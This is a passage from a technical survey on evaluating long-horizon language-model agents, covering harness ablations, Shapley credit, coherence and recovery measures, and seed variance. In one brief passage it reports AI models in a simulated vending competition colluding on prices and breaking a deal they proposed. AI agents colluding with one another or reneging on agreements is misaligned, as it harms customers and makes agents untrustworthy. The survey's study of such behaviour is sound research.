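Much of the knowledge in the skills came from their developers, who drew on human experience of NetHack, watched people and GPT-5 play with the programs, and fixed what went wrong. One program moves the character to a narrow spot where fewer monsters can attack at once, a tactic that Paglieri and colleagues saw agents neglect in 2024.

The program names also contain advice. An agent whose list of actions includes `engrave_elbereth` learns that writing "Elbereth" on the floor is worth doing, and `dip_for_excalibur` suggests a way to get a powerful sword. To measure the effect of these hints, an evaluator could show the agent the names and descriptions but let it use only ordinary commands. If progression rose from 0.69% to, say, 1.0%, the hints would account for about 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points gained, and the rest would come from the programs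 carrying out the actions.

The question of whether the knowledge comes from the model or the harness is more pressing in the short MiniHack tasks. With the skills, GPT-5's success rate rose by an average of 55 percentage points over seven tasks. Three of the tasks are quests that involve crossing a river of lava, and the developers added seven programs for this in MiniHack, including `cross_lava_river` and `freeze_lava_wand`. Choosing one of these programs is much easier than working out that a wand of cold can freeze lava. Even with them, GPT-5 succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the hardest quest, compared with none using ordinary commands.

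An agent can also learn some of what the programs provide through practice. Cupiał and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by trial and error using only ordinary commands, and its progression rose from 0.12% to 1.54%, about the same as the 1.59% the untrained model reached with the skills. But the trained agent reached dungeon level 1.5 on average, while the untrained one with skills reached 2.5, so the trained agent probably earned more of its score by killing monsters near the surface.

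#### Removing one family of skills

Cupiał and colleagues also removed one family of skills at a time, such as combat or item handling, and ran Gemma 4 31B for 64 episodes after each removal. Performance fell most when they removed exploration and navigation. This family includes the program for taking stairs, without which an agent limited to skills could hardly leave the first level, so the drop reflects the loss of a control rather than the loss of knowledge about exploring.

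They therefore repeated the test with agents that could also use ordinary commands. Exploration still mattered most, followed by doors and terrain, then combat, but the losses were generally smaller. To measure the knowledge in a skill, an evaluator should always leave the agent another way to perform the same action.

### Perception and memory modules

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), a set of video games for testing language models, lets evaluators switch two parts of its harness on and off. The perception module turns the game's state into text, and the memory module keeps past moves and adds reflections on them. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the perception module reads the board from the game's software, so a model that can't read the picture still gets the right positions. *lmgame-Bench* found that perception helped most in puzzles like this and memory helped most in 2048, a game about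 merging numbered tiles. Scores were highest with both modules.

*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) found a similar pattern with ten models on four games. The perception module helped most in Sokoban and Tetris, and the memory module in 2048 and Candy Crush. The researchers call the combined effect "additive or even multiplicative", so the gain from using both modules was sometimes larger than the sum of their separate gains.

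Both studies used a paired t-test, which takes the difference between each model's scores with and without the harness and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. If ten models gained 6 points on average and the gains had a standard deviation of 8, the test statistic would be 6 / (8/√10), or about 2.4, just above the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level. This would support an average gain across models like these, but it wouldn't show that each model gained or why.

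*lmgame-Bench* uses OpenAI's o3 to write the reflections in its memory module, whatever model is playing. o3 also describes the screen in Super Mario Bros and in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game. A weak model with the module switched on therefore gets advice from a stronger one, and that advice may include knowledge of the game. To measure memory alone, an evaluator could have the model being tested write its own reflections, or store only the past moves.

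The modules also widened the differences between models, which the researchers consider an advantage because it makes the ranking clearer. But the ranking measures how well each model plays with o3's help, which may differ from how well it would play alone.

### One model, two harnesses

Newly written games have little knowledge to remove, so ablations there mostly measure memory. The clearest example is ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which used two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

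| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best in their column and come from different effort settings. When both scores come from the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort.

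Neither harness tells the model anything about the games, so the gap doesn't come from domain knowledge. More thinking made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter, probably because a model that loses its reasoning after each request has to work out the game again, and extra effort helps it do so. But the gap is still 61 points with reasoning switched off, when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the way the Provider Adapter keeps and condenses the conversation must matter too. ARC Prize changed both features together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

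A larger budget doesn't explain the gap either. At maximum effort, the run in the Provider Adapter cost $17,332 and the run in the Standard harness cost $26,098.

ARC Prize plans to report both scores from now on. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its maker's own features. The higher Provider Adapter score matters more to a customer who can use those features, but using it to rank Astra above a rival that ran only in the Standard harness would be a mistake.

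#### The same harness for everyone

Researchers can avoid such comparisons by running every model in the same harness. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AUTOLAB* with 17 models on 36 engineering tasks, because a model's own contribution is hard to isolate when the harness is built around that model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50.

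But a common harness can suit some models better than others, so testing a model in only one harness can make it look worse than it is. SPRING was built around GPT-4. *AgentKit* (2024), which presents a framework for building agents out of small prompts, ran SPRING with the newer GPT-4 Turbo and got worse results. It suggests that the newer model may have got stuck more often because it followed instructions more consistently, and that it may have been worse at spatial reasoning. With GPT-4 Turbo, *AgentKit*'s own harness earned 80% more reward than SPRING, matching SPRING's original result with GPT-4.

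Running each model in two or three different harnesses would show how much the ranking depends on the harness. Xu and colleagues ran a small comparison with two other harnesses and left harnesses adapted to individual models for later work.

### A searchable record

The record that Fox and colleagues gave their NetHack agents also helped on ARC-AGI-3. They again tested the same coding agent with and without the record, using the 25 public games and allowing 500 actions per game. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% without the record and 41.2% with it. Across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the average gain was 18.0 points.

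Some of these models came out after the public games and may have been trained on them. As with the Kaggle harnesses, this matters less when both versions of the agent use the same model.

To find out which part of the system mattered, Fox and colleagues kept the record and varied the tools the agent could use on it.

| Tools | Score of GPT-5.5 with the record |
|---|---|
| Reading files only | 23.1% |
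| Also text search | 27.2% |
| Also Python | 38.3% |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the record did no better than one that had every tool but no record. The record became valuable when the agent could write Python programs to analyse it. In one game, an agent wrote a simulator of the rules, replayed its past moves in it and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. Python may also have helped with tasks that don't involve the record, such as searching for a route through a maze.

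The record helped most in games where the current board doesn't contain enough information. In one game about moving two blocks through a maze, the agent with the record scored 100% in all five runs, and the agent without it averaged 34.2%. Both agents did well on games where the board largely shows how the puzzle works. This is evidence that the gain comes from memory, because a general improvement in play should have helped in those games too, unless the scores there were already too high to rise much.

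Fox and colleagues also reduced the agent's context from about 244,000 tokens to 64,000. GPT-5.5 with the record scored 44.3%, a slight increase that could be due to chance, while the agent without the record got worse. The two agents start from different scores, so evaluators should compare the change in each agent's score.

### Dividing the credit

The joint effects in these studies create a problem for anyone who wants to say how much of a score is due to each part. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent with and without a manual and a memory tool, and gets these scores:

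| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| No manual | 10 | 16 |
| Manual | 14 | 40 |

The manual and the memory together add 30 points. If the evaluator removes one part at a time from the complete agent, removing the manual lowers the score by 40 − 16 = 24 points and removing the memory lowers it by 40 − 14 = 26. These drops add up to 50 points, which is more than the total gain. If the evaluator adds one part at a time to the bare agent, the manual adds 14 − 10 = 4 points and the memory adds 16 − 10 = 6, a total of only 10.

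The results differ because each part makes the other more useful, as is often true of domain knowledge and coherence. This joint effect is 20 points (40 − 14 − 16 + 10). Removing the parts one at a time counts it twice, while adding them one at a time leaves it out.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out the gains of a group, averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could join. With two parts there are two orders, so the manual gets (4 + 24) / 2 = 14 points and the memory gets (6 + 26) / 2 = 16. These always add up to the total gain, here 30. In general, for a set *N* of *n* parts with score *v*(*S*) for any subset *S*, part *i* gets

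Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all subsets *S* that don't include *i*.

The calculations answer different questions:

- Removing one part at a time shows what the finished agent would lose without that part. A company that wants to cut costs needs this figure, and in this example it should keep both parts.
- Adding one part at a time shows what a bare agent would gain from a single improvement. A team with time to build only one part should choose the memory, though neither will help much alone.
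- The Shapley value divides the total gain among the parts. It is useful for a summary, but it doesn't predict the result of any particular change. Nobody who removed the manual from this agent would see the score fall by 14.

Parts of a harness can also overlap, so that each adds less when the other is present. On Minecraft tasks in a new world, adding Voyager's library to AutoGPT raised the number of successes from 0 to 4, but removing it from Voyager lowered the number only from 12 to 11. The library's Shapley credit is the average of the two effects, (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 successes, and the rest of Voyager's harness gets the other 9.5.

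Fox and colleagues' results on ARC-AGI-3 show the same kind of overlap. They ran GPT-5.5 with and without the record, and with and without deleting the agent's own files after each turn.

| | Agent's files deleted | Agent's files kept |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 19.9% | 24.0% |
| Record | 40.7% | 41.2% |

Keeping its own files added 4.1 points to the agent's score without a record and 0.5 points with one, which is well within chance. The Shapley credits are 19.0 points for the record and 2.3 for the files. The choice of method hardly matters here, since the record gets most of the credit under every method.

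The Shapley value also depends on how the evaluator divides the harness into parts. If the evaluator in the first example counts the manual's two chapters as separate parts, and neither chapter helps without the other, the memory's credit falls from 16 to 12.7 even though the scores haven't changed. The two chapters get 8.7 each, so the manual as a whole gets 17.3 instead of 14. Anyone who publishes Shapley values should therefore also publish the list of parts and the scores used to compute them.

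The number of combinations doubles with each extra part, so the complete calculation for a harness with six parts needs 64 versions of the agent. Running each version for 20 episodes would cost about $5,600 at $4.35 per episode, the average Cupiał and colleagues paid for ordinary commands. Testing only the bare agent, the complete agent, and the agents with one part added to the bare agent or removed from the complete one takes 14 versions and costs about $1,200. If each part gets similar credit when added and when removed, the parts are probably not interacting much, and the other 50 versions are unlikely to be worth the money.

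Small differences in credit can be due to chance. If each of the four scores in the first example had a standard error of 3 points, the joint effect of 20 would have a standard error of 6, so it would probably be real. The 2-point difference between the Shapley credits for the memory and the manual would have a standard error of about 4, so the evaluator couldn't tell which part deserved more credit.

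## Measuring coherence and recovery from errors

Once every agent has the same manual, the remaining gap between an agent and a perfect player reflects badly chosen plans, commands that the interface parsed incorrectly, and unlucky maps, as well as a lack of coherence.

Failures of the surrounding software can also account for a large part of what looks like incoherence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs in which a team of agents tried to answer research questions. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. Counting those 26 runs as incoherence would blame the models for failures that the filter caused.

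An evaluator should therefore measure coherence from what the agent did during the run.

| Measure | How to get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score at different lengths | Run the same task for 50, 200 and 1,000 steps | The later steps may also be harder |
| Time until progress stops | Find the last step that raised the score | There may have been nothing left to do |
| Contradictions of its own records | Compare the agent's statements with the log | The agent may not write down its false beliefs |
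| Repeated failed actions | Count actions that had already failed under the same conditions | Retrying is sensible if something has changed |
| Recovery | Plant an error and compare with an undisturbed run | The agent may lack the knowledge to do the task at all |

### An easy task made longer

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

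Nearly all the models got the first turn right, so they could do the task. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer without reasoning first. Sinha and colleagues define a model's horizon length as the length at which this chance drops below a chosen level. The prompt supplies the knowledge and the plan, so a short horizon here can't come from ignorance of the task.

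The researchers then changed the models' own past answers to find out why accuracy fell. They gave each model a history in which a chosen share of its earlier answers was wrong, and measured how often it handled turn 100 correctly. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so the length of the text alone doesn't explain the drop. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse after one full of errors.

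Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Ignoring earlier steps works well in this task but poorly in a simulated shop, where the agent has to remember what it ordered.

### The vending machine business

Backlund and Petersson's vending machine simulation is a richer test of the same ability. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next day. A second agent plays an on-site worker who stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A formula determines sales from price, weekday, season, weather and product variety, plus some random noise.

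The prompt contains only the last 30,000 tokens of history, but the agent can save notes in three kinds of storage. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran every model five times and had one person do the task once, for five hours, through a chat interface with the same tools.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped | Share of run before sales stopped |
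|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini finished with almost the same net worth, but GPT-4o mini kept selling for twice as many days. The time until sales stopped therefore shows a difference in coherence that the outcome score does not.

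The person was still selling when the session ended on day 67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs lasted roughly 124 days on average, and it gained about $14 a day, compared with the person's $5, so its lead didn't come only from playing longer. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less than models, but they base this mainly on the participant's own view that going bankrupt would be very unlikely. A single run can't show how much people vary.

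Most breakdowns began with the misread delivery date described earlier, and then the agents got stuck in loops. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It e-mailed the supplier every day, and the deadlines in its legal threats shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance. An evaluator can detect such contradictions automatically by comparing the agent's statements about money with its account balance.

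Some agents recovered, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which declared its business a failure at about message 245. Around message 1,081 it noticed that the delivery e-mail had arrived after its failed attempt to restock, so it tried again and made some sales. The final net worth doesn't show that this recovery took more than 800 messages.

### Whether a full memory causes the breakdowns

When the history exceeds 30,000 tokens, the oldest text drops out of the prompt. If this caused the breakdowns, sales should stop soon after the memory fills up. Backlund and Petersson compared the day the memory filled up with the day sales stopped for nine models and found a correlation of only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full.

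The low correlation depends on one model, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its memory filled, and the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Gemini's average and worst results are identical, so its figures may come from a single run. Five of the nine models stopped selling within 15 days after their memory filled. But even a high correlation wouldn't prove that full memory made the models stop, because both dates depend on how many messages a model uses per simulated day.

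The memory ablation is better evidence. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, and the agents with more memory did worse, though even the agent with 10,000 tokens declined over time. Also, orders take only a few days to arrive, so the e-mail an agent misread was probably often still in its prompt.

Other experiments disagree about whether a shorter memory helps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that success falls with the number of steps rather than the length of the text, but its agents declined faster when the researchers limited the context. In contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when it saw only its most recent turns. The running-total task needs only the latest answer, so dropping old text removes errors without losing anything useful. In other tasks, the old text may contain something the agent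 needs, so an evaluator has to repeat the memory ablation in each new environment.

### The successor and its current scores

According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, so agents have more to recover from. It scores only the final money balance, so an evaluator still has to read the transcript to find out when an agent broke down.

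Claude Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 came from a test in which it competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

That balance is about 18% of the makers' $63,000 estimate for a strong human strategy. The comparison is rough because the $63,000 isn't a person's actual result, and rivals on the same street can take customers. The gap also doesn't measure coherence alone, because an agent that never lost track of an order could still fall far short of $63,000 by choosing the wrong products or paying suppliers too much.

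### AutoVend: looking inside the business

AutoVend, the simulation with 20 vending machines, also scores agents on final wealth, but Shi and colleagues added measures of how each agent ran the business. Waste is the share of stock, by cost, that expired or that the agent threw away. The pricing shortfall is the profit an agent missed by not charging the best prices a search could find for the goods on its shelves.

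| Agent | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Waste | Pricing shortfall (yuan per machine per day) | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 30.18 | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 0.17% | 4.32 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 2.45 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 4.22 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 1.32 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 3.29 | 42% |

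Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the least waste and the smallest pricing shortfall but finished second from last. Its machines were completely empty on 25% of machine-days, although the warehouse often held suitable goods. Someone who saw only its final wealth might have guessed that the model knew little about pricing.

These measures also depend on one another. Sonnet 5.5's shelves were nearly empty, so it had little stock to waste and little profit to lose through bad prices, which makes it look better on both measures. GPT-6.1 Sol had by far the largest pricing shortfall partly because it had much more on sale.

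To see whether agents kept improving, Shi and colleagues compared the daily growth in assets on days 16–45 with that on days 136–165. Growth fell in 13 of the 15 runs. The agents may have become less coherent, but the season and their stock had also changed. An evaluator could subtract the change in the rule-based program's growth over the same periods from the change in the agents' growth, as with the solver in the altered games, since the program can't lose coherence.

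In the transcripts, agents also repeat mistakes. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when it had only three units left. It corrected the mistake by sending the three units to one machine, then made the same four impossible requests on day 168. In one run, Kimi K3 kept ordering the same bundle of 21 products, which included 80 units of an item even though it already had 2,158 of them in the warehouse.

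Kimi K3 also made a mistake similar to the vending machine one. On day 170 it tried to restock seven sites while an order was still on its way, and the simulator rejected all 49 requests because the warehouse didn't have enough of the right products. But it then ended the day and waited for the delivery, as the agents in the original test should have done. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common either behaviour is.

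### Detecting a breakdown in the transcript

Someone has to read the transcripts to find such cases, and long runs produce too much text for people to read it all. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes an automatic signal, the meltdown onset point, which is based on how evenly an agent spreads its recent calls among its tools. The measure is entropy,

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of recent calls that went to each tool. If eight calls are split evenly among four tools, the entropy is 2 bits. The method looks for a sudden jump to a high value, which suggests that the agent is trying things without a plan.

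Looking only for jumps in the entropy of the last eight tool calls would miss many of the breakdowns on the vending machine task. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini got stuck skipping to the next day again and again. If all eight calls go to one tool, the entropy is 0. An evaluator should also look for long stretches of the same call with no change in the score.

A language model can read the transcripts instead. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, marking where the earliest serious error occurred and whether anything later contradicted it. That error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the transcript before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

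Wang and colleagues also found that no agent's response removed the false belief or other wrong state, but this doesn't mean that agents can't recover. The sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which an agent corrected its error would probably have succeeded and been excluded. Measuring a recovery rate requires runs that had an error but could still have succeeded or failed.

### Planting a fault

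The surest way to get runs that contain an error is to cause the error. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 12 business tasks in pairs of runs with the same seed, one normal and one with a fault. In the main experiment, the agent's request went through but the confirmation never arrived. An agent that then repeats a payment request may charge the customer twice.

Across 2,880 pairs of runs, one normal and one with a fault, the agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs and 39.0% of the faulty ones. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they completed 46.7% of the faulty runs. This figure is more useful because the agents could evidently do these tasks, so missing knowledge doesn't explain their failures.

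The 46.7% still measures the harness as much as the model. The simplest version of the harness automatically repeated any failed request up to three times. Another version gave each request a unique key so that a server could ignore repeats. For subscription renewals, the keys raised recovery from 40% to 100%, but many servers in the test didn't check for them. On five tasks with no protection against repeats, automatic retries duplicated the action every time. The models were also small (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B), and tasks such as a single wire transfer are weak evidence of whether an agent can recover on day 150 of a simulated business.

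Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard can undo their own mistakes. They started with successful runs and kept only those that succeeded again on every replay of the same actions. They then replayed a run up to a chosen step and let the agent go off course. The agent counted as recovered if the screen matched the earlier state and the rest of the original actions still completed the task.

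Agents that were left to continue rarely returned to the earlier state. When they were told to return to it and given a description of it, they succeeded more than ten times as often. They had the ability but seldom used it without being told to, like the NetHack agents that knew about rotten food and ate it anyway. But the instruction told them that something was wrong and which state to return to, and nobody tells them this in a real run. The test is also strict, because an agent that fixed its mistake another way could count as a failure.

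### Disturbances during a long run

Business simulations can have built-in disturbances. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), where farmers, roasters and retailers trade for 90 simulated days, bad weather cuts farm output to 40% of normal for a week. The week starts between days 22 and 30, depending on the seed, and the agents hear about it three days ahead. *MerchantBench* (2026) simulates an online shop and randomly changes suppliers' prices, withdraws products and delays shipments. The agent can't see how long each disturbance will last.

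To measure recovery, the evaluator also needs a run on the same seed without the disturbance. Suppose an agent earns $500 less over the next 30 days than in its undisturbed run, and a simple rule-based program earns $200 less than in its own. The disturbance may account for about $200 of the agent's loss, and the way the agent handled it for the other $300. Averaging over many seeds would reduce the effect of chance.

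A disturbance can also test foresight, as distinct from recovery. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had agents manage a company's finances for 132 simulated months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when conditions worsened. By then, the human player had built up more than $150 million in cash, while most agents still had about the $15 million they started with. The agents that failed may have consistently followed a plan that did not allow for bad conditions.

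### A simple model of errors and repairs

A small calculation shows why recovery matters so much in long runs. Let *f* be the chance that an agent makes a fatal error at any one step, meaning an error that ends its progress unless the agent repairs it. Let *r* be the share of these errors it does repair. The chance of surviving *n* steps is

(1 − *f*(1 − *r*))^*n*.

With *f* = 0.5% and no repairs, the agent survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If it repairs 80% of its errors, the effective rate falls to 0.1% and the probability rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The number of steps it has an even chance of surviving rises from 139 to 693. Cutting *f* to 0.1% without any repairs would have the same effect.

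An 80% repair rate may be too high for small models. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3 8B recovered from 18.7% of its faulty steps on two sets of multi-step tasks, and it fixed every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the transcripts. With *r* = 18.7%, the agent in the example would survive 1,000 steps only about 1.7% of the time. The comparison is loose, though, because many of Qwen3's errors probably weren't fatal.

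The formula assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. But in Sinha and colleagues' tests with altered histories, earlier errors made later ones more likely for models that answer without reasoning. The repair rate may not stay constant either. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that an agent has fewer ways to recover as a run goes on, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

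*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* describes success as falling by a constant proportion with each step, but also reports that the risk of failure grows during a run. If the risk grows, the constant proportion is only an approximation, and extrapolating it from short runs overestimates success on long ones. Suppose the risk per step rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.9% over 1,000 steps. An evaluator who watches only the first 200 steps would see an average risk of 0.18% per step and predict that about 16% of runs will survive all 1,000 steps, when only about 0.7% would.

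Errors also cluster around particular events. The vending agents tended to fail when a delivery was due, and the finance agents when economic conditions shifted. Doubling the number of steps in such a task adds less risk than the formula predicts if the extra steps contain none of these events.

The risk per step may also differ between runs. Suppose half the runs start with a good plan and have a risk of 0.1% per step, while the other half start badly and have a risk of 0.9%. The average risk is still 0.5%, but about 18% of all runs survive 1,000 steps, nearly all from the good half. An average over steps would not show this, so the evaluator should plot the share of runs still making progress at each step and let some runs continue to the full length.

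## Estimating how much of a score is luck

Some runs on a long task end early while others progress for hundreds of steps, and part of that difference is luck. The luck can come from the seed, from random events during play, such as whether a blow lands, or from random sampling of the model's words.

Evaluators often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to 0 to reduce randomness, but runs still differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and found that scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at a higher setting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to the providers' infrastructure and reports a spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs on these tasks. Most providers also offer no reliable way to fix the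 model's random seed, according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025).

The amount of luck depends on the task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times and averaged 90.82%, with a standard deviation of 1.79 points. It fully solved 42 tasks every time and never fully solved six; the other two changed between success and failure. *GameWorld* (2026) reran its 34 games ten times and found that most of the variation came from a few of them, such as Wordle. An evaluator can save money by running those games more often than the rest.

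### Splitting the variance

To separate the seed's difficulty from the other two sources, the evaluator runs the agent several times on each of several seeds. If *Y* is the score and *s* the seed, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *s*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *s*)]

The variation in an agent's scores has two parts. The first is how much its average score differs from seed to seed. The second is how much its scores differ between runs on the same seed, averaged over seeds.

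Suppose an agent plays each of 20 seeds four times. The variance between runs on the same seed averages 40, and the variance of the 20 seed averages is 70. Averaging four runs still leaves a variance of 40/4 = 10 from run-to-run noise, so the seeds account for 70 − 10 = 60. The total variance is 60 + 40 = 100, which gives a standard deviation of 10, and 60% of the variance comes from the seeds.

Splitting the 40 between random events and the model requires software that draws the game's random numbers separately from the agent's. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, did this for tabletop games. They fixed the seed for every shuffle and dice throw, then played 1,000 games with different seeds for the players, and repeated this for 200 game seeds. If *e* stands for the random events, the full split is

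Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *s*]) + E[Var(E[*Y* | *s*, *e*] | *s*)] + E[Var(*Y* | *s*, *e*)].

Suppose an agent's scores have a variance of 100 across all runs, 40 across runs with the same map but different events, and 25 across repeated runs with the same map and the same events. Then the model's own sampling accounts for 25 of the 100, events for 15 and the map for 60.

The split applies only to the agent tested. In earlier work, Goodman and colleagues found that chance made no difference to results in the board game Catan, although human players know that the starting layout matters. They suspected that their artificial players were too weak to exploit a good position.

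#### More seeds or more repeats

With *S* seeds and *R* runs on each, the variance of the average score is

(*σ*s² + *σ*w²/*R*) / *S*,

where *σ*s² is the variance between seeds and *σ*w² the variance within them. For the agent above, 40 runs on 40 different seeds give a variance of 2.5 and a standard error of about 1.6 points. Ten seeds played four times each also take 40 runs, but the standard error is about 2.6. When seeds are free, as in NetHack, the evaluator should use a new one for every run and repeat seeds only to measure the split.

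Repeated runs make more sense when new tasks are expensive to write. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives the best number of runs per task as √(*σ*w²*c*p / (*σ*s²*c*g)), where *σ*w² is the variance between runs of the same task, *σ*s² is the variance between tasks, *c*p is the cost of preparing a task and *c*g is the cost of one run. If *σ*w² is 40, *σ*s² is 60 and a task costs six times as much as a run, the best number is two. Repeats can't make up for having few tasks, though. On that paper's 99 programming problems, they could narrow the confidence intervals by at most 2% to 23%, depending on the model.

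Repeated runs on one seed aren't independent, so the evaluator shouldn't count them as separate results. Counting the ten seeds played four times as 40 results would give a standard error of 1.6, when the true figure is 2.6. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) avoids this mistake by averaging the three episodes that share a seed before calculating the uncertainty over ten seeds.

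The published error bar should also come with a statement of what it covers. The standard deviations that Li and colleagues report for their 20 newly written games come from repeated trials on those same games, so they show how much a rerun might differ but not whether the ranking would hold on 20 other games.

### The same seeds for every agent

If two agents play the same seeds, an easy map helps both and partly cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. For agents A and B with standard deviations *σ*A and *σ*B, and a correlation *ρ* between their scores on shared seeds, the variance of the difference is

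*σ*A² + *σ*B² − 2*ρσ*A*σ*B.

Suppose two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 10 across runs. On separate seeds, the scores are uncorrelated and the variance of their difference is 200 per pair of runs. On shared seeds with a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls to 100 + 100 − 120 = 80. A standard error of 2.5 for the mean difference requires a variance of 6.25, so the evaluator needs 200/6.25 = 32 runs per agent on separate seeds but 80/6.25 = 12.8, rounded up to 13, on shared seeds. We'd expect a correlation of 0.6 if 60 of each agent's 100 points of variance came from the seed and an easy or hard seed moved both scores equally.

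Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested shared seeds in a simulated economy, comparing a government's learned tax policy with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.052 when runs were paired by seed. Analysing the same 44 runs as if the seeds were unrelated gave an interval from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, too wide to show whether inequality fell.

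The scores of two language-model agents will usually correlate less than this, because Sharma's two versions went through the same training and differed in one policy. In the customer-service experiments by Zhang and colleagues, scores on shared tasks correlated at 0.34 to 0.55, because some tasks were harder for both versions of the agent. Repeated runs of the same task with the same random seed were essentially uncorrelated. The simulated customer was a language model, and its first message differed in 59% of same-seed pairs even at temperature 0. Testing both versions on the same tasks therefore removed the luck of drawing a hard task, but averaging out the remaining luck required more runs.

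Shared seeds can make a comparison less precise if the maps that suit one agent tend to be bad for the other. With a correlation of −0.2, the variance in the example rises to 240 and the evaluator needs 39 runs. A few trial runs will show whether the correlation is positive.

### What chance and simple rules earn

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent with no skill would get. The usual baseline is an agent that acts at random, but one that follows a simple fixed rule may score much higher.

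In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player poker against a very strong program. They also tested four trivial players. They measured winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.

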